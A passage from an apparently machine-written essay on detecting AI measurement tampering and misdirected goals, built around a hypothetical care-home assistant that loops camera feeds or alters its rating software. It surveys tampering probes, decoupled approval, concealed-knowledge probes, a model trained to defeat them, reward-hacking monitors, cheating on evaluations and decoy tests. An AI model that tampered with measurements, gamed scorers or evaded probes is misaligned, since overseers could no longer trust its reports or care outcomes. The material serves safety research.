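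| Generated stories | An AI in a story really makes its target profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by telephone and in the transactions, as predicted by GPT-4 | The AI forges the website and the records | 3,825 |
| Text properties | A passage meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited passage has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits | 5,313 |
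| Function correctness | A piece of code does what its description asks | The results of several tests | Code that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests only add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2 | 113,560 |

The first dataset puts the vault thought experiment into code. The researchers produced the fakes in these datasets, mostly by writing code templates and prompts, and no AI tampered with anything.

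### How the 2023 detectors worked

Each detector starts with a language model that the researchers trained to predict the measurements, including the false ones. Like the predictor in the vault, this model may have to represent the real outcome to predict them. Most of the methods then train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

The most successful method overall, probing for evidence of tampering, uses failed attempts at tampering. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a summary of the same work, gives the example of an AI that hacks one of two cameras, so the two videos contradict each other. The method treats untrusted examples with contradictory measurements as tampering and trusted examples as free of it, and trains a probe to distinguish them. The probe is meant to also flag cases where the AI hacked both cameras.

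A second method, the dirtiness probe, learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones and relies on fake positives looking stranger than real ones. A third method starts by deleting the part of the internal activity that indicates whether all the measurements look good. It then trains a probe on the trusted examples, and the probe has to base its answer on something else, possibly the outcome itself.

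*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model. The model still learns each measurement from all the data, but it learns the combined verdict only from trusted examples and from untrusted examples where at least one measurement looks bad. It therefore never learns to label fake positives as good.

On the vault data, the evidence probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about how good these scores are. According to its results section, no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, four did. The evidence probe was also the best method on the stories, though far from perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than guessing, meaning they tended to rate fakes above real successes. The evidence probe beat the simple baselines on text properties, but no method beat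 them on function correctness.

A detector also needs a cutoff score below which someone investigates. To set one on the vault data, Roger and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores, one for fakes and one for real positives, and aimed to let 5 per cent of the fakes through. The two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent. A care home's scores might not form two clear groups.

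The results on function correctness are probably more relevant to the care home. Code that is simply wrong often passes some tests and fails others, so contradictory results are weak evidence of tampering. Likewise, Mrs Aldous may toss and turn after a good day, and a nurse may miss a grimace. The designers should first count how often the readings disagree on days when a doctor was present. If they often do, a probe trained on disagreement will mostly learn to detect restless nights instead of tampering.

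Too little disagreement is also suspicious. If three independent channels are each wrong on 5 per cent of days, all three agree on about 86 per cent of days, and the chance of a month without disagreement is about 1 per cent. A faker who makes every channel match could easily produce such a month.

Detecting tampering is harder if the night porter tries to loop the feed, because his attempt may leave the same traces whether it succeeds or the assistant blocks it, and the evidence probe cannot distinguish the two. Roger and colleagues also limit their hopes to concrete outcomes that people can measure soon afterwards. These include whether Mrs Aldous fell this afternoon, but not whether her new medication will shorten her life.

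### What has improved since 2023

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where several explanations fit the training data equally well, so a classifier may learn the wrong one. Its method trains several classifiers that fit the labelled examples equally well, finds the new, unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples. A person can then label a few of them and keep the classifier that gets them right.

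For the care home, this would be a good way to decide where to send the doctor. Suppose the assistant looped the feed on 10 of the last 1,000 days. Ten checks on randomly chosen days would find a loop only about one time in ten. If one classifier had come to follow Mrs Aldous's condition and another the camera file, they would disagree on the looped days, and nearly every check could find one. (The doctor would need something to check after the event, such as a blood test or Mrs Aldous's own memory of the day.)

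The designers must estimate the smallest share of cases on which the rival classifiers should disagree. A version that assumed 50 per cent did badly when the true share was lower. If the designers assumed 10 per cent and only 1 per cent of days had loops, the method would force the classifiers to disagree about ordinary days. Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on the 2023 tampering datasets without using the untrusted measurements. This reduces the information a detector needs but does not make detection reliable.

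Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to flag unusual activity inside models without specifying its cause. They trained models to answer correctly when the question mentioned a character like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned one like "Bob". They then trained detectors on easy Alice questions and tested whether the detectors could flag the Bob questions in a harder set. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, where scores on several tasks were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task.

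They also found a flaw in the original test. It used only the two names, so a detector could do well by checking whether the name was Alice. When they used sixteen names of each kind, detection became harder on most tasks. A care-home detector could go wrong in the same way if the same technician stages every practice loop, because it may learn to recognise his login.

### Feedback that an agent can push around

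Designers can also test whether a training method encourages tampering. Ordinary reinforcement learning simulators cannot show this, because they deliver the reward through a channel the agent cannot affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world where feedback reaches the agent only through *registers*, which are physical objects the agent can affect.

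In one task, the agent collects apples, and its reward is the distance between two blocks along one axis. If the base block is at 0, the program gives a reward of 1 by placing the second block at 1. If the agent pushes the second block to 5, it receives 5 until the program next writes a reward and moves the block back. If it pushes the base block to −4, every later reading is 4 too high, because the program still places the second block relative to the base block's original position.

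The simulator computes a true reward from the apples actually collected and never shows it to the agent. Researchers can therefore compare the reward an agent received with the reward it earned. A care home has no hidden score like this, and the closest equivalent is probably a doctor's visits.

In Kumar and colleagues' formula for the corruption, the agent takes an action and submits a query *K* at each step. The true feedback is *D* = δ(*S*, *K*), where *S* is the current state of the world. But the agent receives *c*(*S*′, *K*, *D*), where *S*′ is the state after its action and *c* describes how that state distorts the feedback. The query does not have to be about the action the agent takes.

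Uesato and others used this freedom in a method called *decoupled approval*, which they developed alongside REALab. The agent samples two actions independently from its current policy. It performs the first, asks for approval of the second, and uses the answer to learn only about the second. If the first action tampers with the feedback, the tampered answer therefore doesn't reinforce it.

Suppose the manager would rate proper care at 4 and altering the rating software at 1. The assistant currently alters the software on half the evenings, and on those evenings every rating comes in as a 5.

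| Action the assistant asks about | Average rating if it asks about the action it took | Average rating if it draws the two actions separately |
|---|---|---|
| Proper care | 4 | 4.5 |
| Altering the software | 5 | 3 |

With separate draws, a question about either action is equally likely to fall on a tampered evening. The tampering raises both averages, and care stays ahead by 1.5 points. In REALab, agents trained on ordinary reward learned to tamper with the blocks, while agents trained with decoupled approval could do the task without learning to tamper.

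The protection weakens the more often the agent already tampers. If it tampers on 99 per cent of evenings, the lead in the example shrinks to 0.03 points, which typing errors could hide. The tampering must also affect all questions alike. If the altered software raised only the ratings for altering the software, that action would take the lead once the assistant performed it on more than three-quarters of evenings. The method also protects the rating only after the manager has decided on it, so she may still approve plans she does not understand.

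### Reading what a model does not report

Roger and colleagues looked inside a model to judge a set of measurements. A developer might also look inside an assistant to check what the assistant says. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) borrows the Concealed Information Test from police work. In this test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and measures whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one.

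The version for language models uses multiple-choice questions. It starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, it subtracts the average internal activity at the wrong options from the activity at the right one. The average of these differences is a direction *w* in the model's internal activity. On a new question, each option *j* gets the score *r*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ · *w*, where *x*ⱼ is the activity at that option. The highest-scoring option is the one the model "recognises". The method then subtracts the score of the option the model gave from the highest score. If the four options score 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 and the model gives the second, the gap is 0.7, which suggests that it is hiding an answer.

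The table gives the accuracy of the reading, from 0 to 1. The baseline is its accuracy on questions whose answers the model does not know, and guessing would score 0.25.

| Model | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to hide their answers | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Model trained to hide them unless it sees a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Model trained to hide them by imitating a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
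| Password-locked model built by other researchers | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| Model after training to remove the knowledge | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Model trained to defeat the reading | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for the trained and locked models, which leaves out the 0.63. The gap calculation also gave weaker results than the readings themselves. Its AUROC for separating hidden answers from unknown ones was 0.718 on the model with the trigger. A detector that used only the model's outputs scored 0.645. The reading was more useful against confident false answers. As one model grew more confident in them, the AUROC of the output-based detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of the internal detector stayed near 0.95.

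The last row of the table shows the most serious failure. Dingeto trained a model to keep its ability, hide its answers and leave no trace that the reading could use. Without its trigger, this model chose the right answer only 11 per cent of the time. That is worse than guessing, so the model must still have been working out the answers to avoid them. More powerful probes also failed to find the answers. Dingeto had earlier reported that a fixed probe could overcome this attack, but retracted the claim because the test had included questions used to fit the probe.

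This is a reason for caution about the earlier suggestion that developers reward an assistant for calculating its answers in the right way. Such a reward could train the assistant to change whatever the probe reads without changing the rest of its behaviour. It seems safer to keep at least one reading out of training and use it only for audits.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of a model gaming its reward often appeared in its internal activity before its output. These early signs could give staff time to stop an action, but the result comes from one benchmark and a few model families.

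False alarms may be a bigger practical problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), researchers replayed records of Gemini's work through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model for signs of falsification. The probe had a high AUROC, 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of the falsified records when it raised false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, a turn being one step in the work. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 18.9 per cent.

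If the care-home assistant took 50 turns a day and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, staff would get at least one on 64 per cent of the days when nothing had been tampered with, and would soon stop checking the alarms.

### When the sensors have fooled everyone

An internal reading can at best show what the assistant's world model represents, so its usefulness depends on whether the assistant knows about the tampering. If the assistant looped the feed itself, its model probably includes that fact, and a reading might show that it expects Mrs Aldous to be in pain while the camera and the nurse's report both look good. The same applies if the porter looped the feed and the assistant noticed the curtain moving the same way every twenty minutes.

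If the porter's loop has also fooled the assistant, the reading will match the false footage. The designers then need evidence from outside the assistant, such as the random camera test or a visit to the room.

A reading may also pick up the wrong variable. Dingeto's questions came from examinations and quizzes, where the correct answer is also the one that informed people would give, so we cannot tell from the experiments whether the reading tracks what is true or what people would mark as correct. The same problem came up earlier in the care home, where a reading might track Mrs Aldous's pain or the nurse's conclusion about it. We can test which one it tracks on days when a doctor's visit reveals that the two differ.

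### High scores without the task

Current models sometimes score well without doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. The larger number is well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably, but the gap is too big to ignore. In August 2026, METR also reported that agents in another evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how that evaluation's scorer worked.

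These models may take shortcuts because they value scores, which would correspond to the reward goal in the care home. The shortcuts may instead be habits of the kind that Turner expects training to produce, without any interest in the score. The model may have understood the task as "make the tests pass", which is sometimes what a user wants. It may also study a scorer to find out what the task requires, as a student might read a mark scheme before an exam.

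Designers can separate some of these explanations by changing the conditions. They could disconnect the rating software from the assistant's input for an evening, tell the assistant they have done so, and leave it able to alter the software. If the assistant alters the software, the prospect of receiving a five does not explain much. If it leaves the software alone, that fits the reward goal, but the assistant may also have suspected a test. Several trials with different wording and shortcuts would be more informative than one.

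A designer can act on the result before knowing why the assistant altered its ratings. An assistant that does this should not control the rating software, whatever its reason. But the reason affects the remedy. Clearer instructions might correct a misunderstanding, but an assistant that wanted ratings of five would only learn from them which methods the manager had thought of.

### A checklist for the care home

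The designers should run these checks before the assistant gains access to a new system and repeat them afterwards. They should also stage some loops and forged reports, because if a check misses these, the designers have little reason to trust it to catch real tampering.

| What to measure | What counts as a warning | What a clean result leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| How each camera responds to random changes of its settings | A missing, late or unfamiliar response | That the assistant could not imitate the response, or that a calm face means comfort |
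| How often the camera, mattress sensor and report disagree, compared with trusted days | Much more disagreement than usual, or almost none | That the channels have no common fault |
| The rating the manager entered and the rating the assistant received | Any difference | That the manager knew the truth |
| Mrs Aldous's condition at unannounced visits by a doctor | Pain on a day when every reading looked good | That the assistant could not predict the visits |
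| The answer a probe finds inside the assistant and the answer the assistant gives | A large gap between them, especially on staged loops | That the assistant has not learned to evade the probe, that it knows the truth, or that the probe tracks more than the nurse's opinion |
| Performance with cheating counted first as success and then as failure | A large difference | That the assistant would not cheat if it had an easier way or expected nobody to notice |

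Even a long run of clean visits doesn't rule out tampering. If 1 per cent of the days that looked good were false, a doctor who visited on 300 of them, chosen at random, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. An assistant that tampers only when it knows the doctor is away could pass any number of visits.

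## Checking with humanlike decoys

A doctor can check whether Mrs Aldous is as well as the evidence suggests, but that check doesn't show what the assistant would do for a figure that only looks like a resident. To find that out, the designers need *humanlike decoys*, which are objects, images or text that show the usual signs of a person where there is no person. The mannequins in the 2003 exchange were imaginary decoys, but a care home can use a real mannequin.

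The simplest test is to put the mannequin in a bed and see whether the assistant looks after it, but the assistant may look after anything in a bed, including a pile of laundry. A better test separately varies whether a person is present and whether the usual signs of a person are.

### Four beds on a cold night

Suppose the designers prepare four bedrooms and open the windows on a cold night. The assistant can protect whoever is inside by turning up the heating and sending a nurse. In the first room, a volunteer lies facing the camera, fidgeting and murmuring. In the second, a volunteer lies still under a duvet, facing the wall. The third bed holds a mannequin with a realistic face and a hidden speaker that plays breathing and occasional groans. The fourth bed is empty.

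The designers repeat this on many nights and record how often the assistant acts. These rates are invented:

| | Usual signs | No usual signs | Difference the signs make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 96% | 40% | 56 points |
| No person | 90% | 2% | 88 points |
| Difference the person makes | 6 points | 38 points | |

On average, the signs raise the rate by 72 points and the person raises it by 22. When the signs are there, a real person adds only 6 points. With 50 nights per room, that gap could easily be chance, and it would take about 500 nights per room to be confident that it is real. The 40 per cent rate for quiet volunteers is worrying whatever explains it, because the assistant left six out of ten of them in the cold.

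An assistant that cares only about people could produce all four rates, so we can't conclude from them that the assistant cares mostly about signs. Suppose it protects everyone it believes is there and accidentally heats 2 per cent of the beds it believes are empty. It would produce these rates if it believed that someone was present on 96 per cent of nights with the fidgeting volunteer, 39 per cent with the quiet one, 90 per cent with the mannequin and none with the empty bed. An assistant that wanted comfortable-looking figures could produce the same rates by noticing the signs equally often. The test cannot distinguish a mistaken belief from a misdirected goal because it measures only what the assistant responds to.

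### Telling the assistant about the decoy

To tell these two explanations apart, the designers repeat the test after showing the assistant that the decoy is a decoy. A technician carries the mannequin up to the camera, takes off its head, switches the speaker off and on, and puts everything back. If the rate of protection then falls from 90 to 5 per cent, the assistant had mistaken the mannequin for a person. If it falls only to about 85 per cent, the assistant's goal is probably attached to the signs.

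The rate may also stay high because the assistant didn't understand or believe the technician. The designers can check this by asking it to predict something that differs between a person and a decoy, such as whether the figure will eat breakfast.

The assistant may also be cautious. Suppose it loses 1 point for heating a room and 50 for leaving a person in the cold. Heating is then worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 2 per cent. If the assistant thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the technician has made a mistake, or that a resident has since climbed into the bed, it will keep heating the room for the sake of people.

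A fall to 5 per cent is also ambiguous. The assistant may have worked out that the manager would give it no credit for warming a mannequin, in which case it has the staff goal.

Two more conditions help. In one, the technician truthfully tells the assistant that there is a person under the duvet. In the other, the assistant knows about the mannequin but the manager, who has agreed to be fooled now and then, believes it is a resident. The explanations predict roughly these rates:

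| Condition | Values people and was fooled | Values people and takes no chances | Values the signs | Values the manager's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, and both the assistant and the manager know | 5% | 85% | 85% | 5% |
| Person without signs, and both know | 95% | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Decoy, and only the assistant knows | 5% | 85% | 85% | 90% |

No two columns match, so the three conditions together can distinguish these explanations. Real results would be messier, partly because an assistant can have several goals at once. An assistant that recognised the test and wanted to pass it could also produce the results in the first column.

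### Will the assistant pay for decoys?

An assistant that sets up a humanlike decoy itself already knows the decoy isn't a person, so nobody has to convince it of that. The designers can therefore learn a good deal by giving the assistant the chance to set one up.

Suppose the assistant decides how a porter spends ten spare hours a week. In an hour, he can take one resident to the garden or dress four mannequins and seat them in a disused lounge with a camera. If the assistant wants its residents to be well, the mannequins are worth nothing to it. If it wants as many comfortable-looking figures as possible, an hour spent on mannequins adds four, while an outing adds at most one.

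The designers can then increase the time each mannequin takes. If the assistant keeps choosing mannequins until each one takes a full hour, it values a mannequin about as much as an outing. If it stops once an hour yields fewer than four, it values an outing about four times as much as a mannequin. Varying the time can reveal an assistant that cares partly about residents and partly about appearances, whereas a single offer of mannequins that take very little time might make it look entirely indifferent to people.

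An assistant might buy mannequins as company for the residents, because some people with dementia find dolls comforting. That explanation fails if the assistant keeps the mannequins in a locked lounge where no resident can see them. The manager should not see the lounge camera's footage either, because the assistant might then be buying the mannequins to impress her.

If the assistant buys nothing, the result is weaker evidence, because the assistant may expect the staff to find the mannequins and restrict what it can do, and so wait for a better opportunity. Mannequins would also not tempt an assistant that wanted Mrs Aldous's own face to look relaxed. The designers would need to offer that assistant sedatives instead, in a simulation.

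### Cars that brake for projected pedestrians

Researchers have tested many real systems with decoys, but mostly to learn what fools them. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. When they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the Tesla's autopilot braked. It also stopped the car for a stop sign that appeared for an eighth of a second in a billboard advertisement.

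The car's radar and ultrasonic sensors had not detected these objects. Nassi and colleagues think the car probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and braked on the camera's evidence alone. That would put it in the second column of the table above, for an assistant that takes no chances. Braking for a projection is evidence of what the system recognises and how cautious it is, but it doesn't suggest that the car values the appearance of pedestrians, and nobody expects a car to seek out projections to brake for.

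They also built a detector that uses only a camera and judges an object by its light, context, surface and depth. It had a detection rate of 99.4 per cent with no false alarms. So the camera image contained enough information to expose the projections, but developers had not trained the object detectors to tell real objects from fake ones.

These results concern systems from 2020 and may not apply to current cars. More recent work suggests that adding a sensor does not fully solve the problem. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports a test on KITTI, a collection of recorded driving scenes, in which researchers added matching false data for a camera and for lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A model that combined the two sensors detected pedestrians that did not exist, with a mean confidence of 0.56. The paper calls the confidence in these phantoms alarmingly high. In one scene,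 the model's confidence was 0.59 for the false pedestrian and 0.83 for a real car. A designer might be able to use that difference, but the model still accepted the phantom as a valid object. As with the care home's compromised server, both channels carried matching false information.

A false detection can also affect how a vehicle drives. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a self-driving test vehicle braked hard for a false obstacle that only its lidar had detected, which could have caused a rear-end collision. The false obstacle was another vehicle, not a pedestrian.

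### Telling a live face from a photograph

Banks and governments that check identity online need to know whether a camera is pointed at a live face or at a photograph, a screen or a mask. *Ghost Attack* (2026) compares this problem with that of the projected pedestrians, because in both cases the system loses information about depth.

Recognising whose face it is does not help much in telling a real person from a picture. According to *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026), earlier studies found, with few exceptions, that face recognition systems accepted printed or replayed faces more than 90 per cent of the time. The systems that were better at recognising real faces also seemed easier to fool. This makes sense, since a good photograph of a person closely resembles that person.

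Separate detectors look for signs of life, and on old benchmarks they make almost no errors. *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026) reports no errors on Replay-Attack, a dataset more than a decade old, and several other methods match that result.

Commercial products do worse in tests by the US Department of Homeland Security. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one system in an earlier round failed on 88 per cent of the screens and printouts, although the median was only 2 per cent. A later round covered six *active* systems, which require the user to do something such as turn their head, and twelve *passive* systems, which judge an ordinary image or video. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the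 passive systems met the department's threshold for stopping decoys.

A live-face test can accept a decoy or refuse a real person, the same two errors the assistant can make in the four bedrooms. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. They photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and ran the images through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to refuse about 1 per cent of real people.

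| System and conditions | Decoys accepted | Real people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive system in the later government round | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| One active system in that round | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Another active system in that round | 0% | About 6% |
| Nine passive systems, office light, average | Not tested | 4% |
| Nine passive systems, volunteers taking their own pictures, average | Not tested | 8% |
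| Nine passive systems, near darkness, average | Not tested | 14% |

The products differed widely, which the averages don't show. One system refused nobody in office light, but on one of the phones it refused 66 per cent of people in near darkness. Only one of the nine systems refused less than 3 per cent of people on every phone in every condition. A bedroom at night is closer to the dark condition than to the office, so a system might wrongly refuse the volunteer lying quietly under the duvet.

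Distance has a similar effect. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tested detectors on 22,033 video frames of live people, decoys and people wearing props, at distances from 1 to 100 metres. The best detector was right 98.48 per cent of the time. None of the detectors mistook a standalone decoy for a live person, and most false alarms came from real people who were far away. A system tuned to reject decoys may achieve this by overlooking people, which is usually a worse mistake in a care home than accepting a decoy.

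Asking for a response helps expose a decoy, much as random changes of zoom help expose a recording. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested whether a detector could tell live video from real-time face swaps, in which software puts one person's face on another. The detector ranked a live session and a fake one correctly with probability 0.878 when people sat still and 0.988 when they performed gestures. The study had only six subjects and two face-swapping tools, and covering part of the face made detection harder with one of the tools. A nurse could likewise ask the figure in the bed to raise a hand, but the test would not distinguish a sleeping resident from the mannequin, since neither would respond.

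These live-face results concern only recognition. The detector outputs a verdict, and the tests don't show what a system would do about a decoy it had correctly identified.

### Words and faces that disagree

The HappyFaces benchmark applies the idea of the crossed test to image classifiers. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. As *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* explains, the word and the expression always agree in the labelled images, so the labels cannot show which one matters. A second, unlabelled set contains all four combinations.

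The learner has to produce two classifiers from this, one that follows the word and one that follows the expression. A person can then choose between them by answering one question about a smiling face marked "SAD". This takes less work than labelling thousands of images, and the learner finds out from the answer both how to treat that image and which goal the designers had in mind.

The baseline score is about 75 per cent, which a learner can get by noticing only the word and using it for both classifiers. If the four combinations are equally common, it gets every word and half of the expressions right. The task becomes harder as conflicting images become rarer. One method, DivDis, did best when about half of the unlabelled images were in conflict. The disagreement method of Daniels and colleagues can be set for rarer conflicts, such as the care home's looped days.

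Anyone who already knows the two features can cheat by cropping the image to show only the word or only the face. This defeats the purpose of a test of learning, but a care home should do the equivalent whenever it can. If the designers know that the footage can differ from the resident's actual condition, they have no reason to make the assistant discover it.

Modern models still rely on superficial cues. *Reading Smiles* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on photographs of faces. How well they recognised emotions depended on whether the person's teeth were visible, and GPT-4o, which performed best, relied heavily on features such as eyebrow position. This could matter in a care home where many residents remove their dentures at night.

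Neither result is directly about goals. HappyFaces comes closer, because an assistant rewarded by the word classifier would have reason to write "HAPPY" on things. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer still, because it tests whether language models learn people's fundamental values or only their surface preferences. But a model can learn what someone values without coming to value it, as Byrnes's examples of soldiers and sociopaths illustrate.

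### Language models and their users

If a language model's goal is to serve "the user", its value pointer has to identify that user from text. The model receives everything as one stream, with labels marking some passages as the user's and others as the output of a tool, such as a web search. A passage's writing style can suggest that the user wrote it, but its label records the actual source.

The two can be crossed, as with the mannequin and the volunteer. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports probes of four models' internal activity. The probes gave text in a user's style an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent of being the user's, even when it was labelled as a tool's output. Like the 90 per cent for the uninformed decoy, this result concerns recognition. A model that mistakes an imitation for its user may still aim to serve the real user.

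Simulated users are a more elaborate decoy. Developers often test an assistant by having another language model play the customer. People can no longer reliably spot the best of these simulations:

- In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side. They picked out the real one over 98 per cent of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5 per cent of the time when a specially trained one did.
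- In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators took the simulated user of a coding assistant for the real one in 46 per cent of 312 judgements, which is not reliably different from guessing.
- In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged 72 per cent of simulated sessions and 75 per cent of real ones to be human, although the study used only 16 transcripts of each kind.

Other tests still find a difference between human and simulated conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) measures how far a judge's accuracy at telling them apart is from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The gap was 38.7 points for its own simulator and 42.3 for Claude Opus 5. A simulation can therefore fool a group of annotators and still contain a pattern that something else, possibly the assistant under test, could detect.

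Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reviews research that found that simulated users cooperate too readily and that the choice of simulator changes how successful an assistant appears.

*PRISM-X* (2026) comes closest to showing that models treat simulated users differently. In conversations with people, the user's flattery and the model's reinforced each other. In simulated conversations, the model's flattery still encouraged the user's, but the user's flattery reduced the model's. The simulated users also kept seeking a personal relationship no matter how the model responded, and the model gradually disengaged.

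The model may have noticed that it wasn't talking to a person. It may equally have withdrawn because the sender kept asking for friendship and ignored its replies, as it might have done with a person. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the messages differed as well as their source. A better experiment would give the model identical messages and vary only a credible notice of whether a person or a program wrote them. If the model then made less effort to protect the program's supposed health or money, this would be evidence that its goal concerns people, though weaker evidence if the notice also made the model suspect a test.

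The informed-decoy test requires the assistant to know that it is dealing with a decoy, but that knowledge would invalidate an ordinary safety test with simulated users. An assistant that values people and recognizes the simulation may be careless with a simulated patient even though it would be careful with a real one. An assistant that values good test results may be careful only with the simulated patient.

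The choice test avoids some of this, because it measures what the assistant seeks out. Suppose the care-home assistant also answers messages from residents' families. Each day the designers give it a fixed amount of computing time, which it can use to answer families or to run a program that writes thank-you messages from families who do not exist. They tell it what the program does and make sure the manager never sees these thank-you messages. If the assistant keeps running the program while Mrs Aldous's daughter waits for a reply, its goal has probably attached to the thanks.
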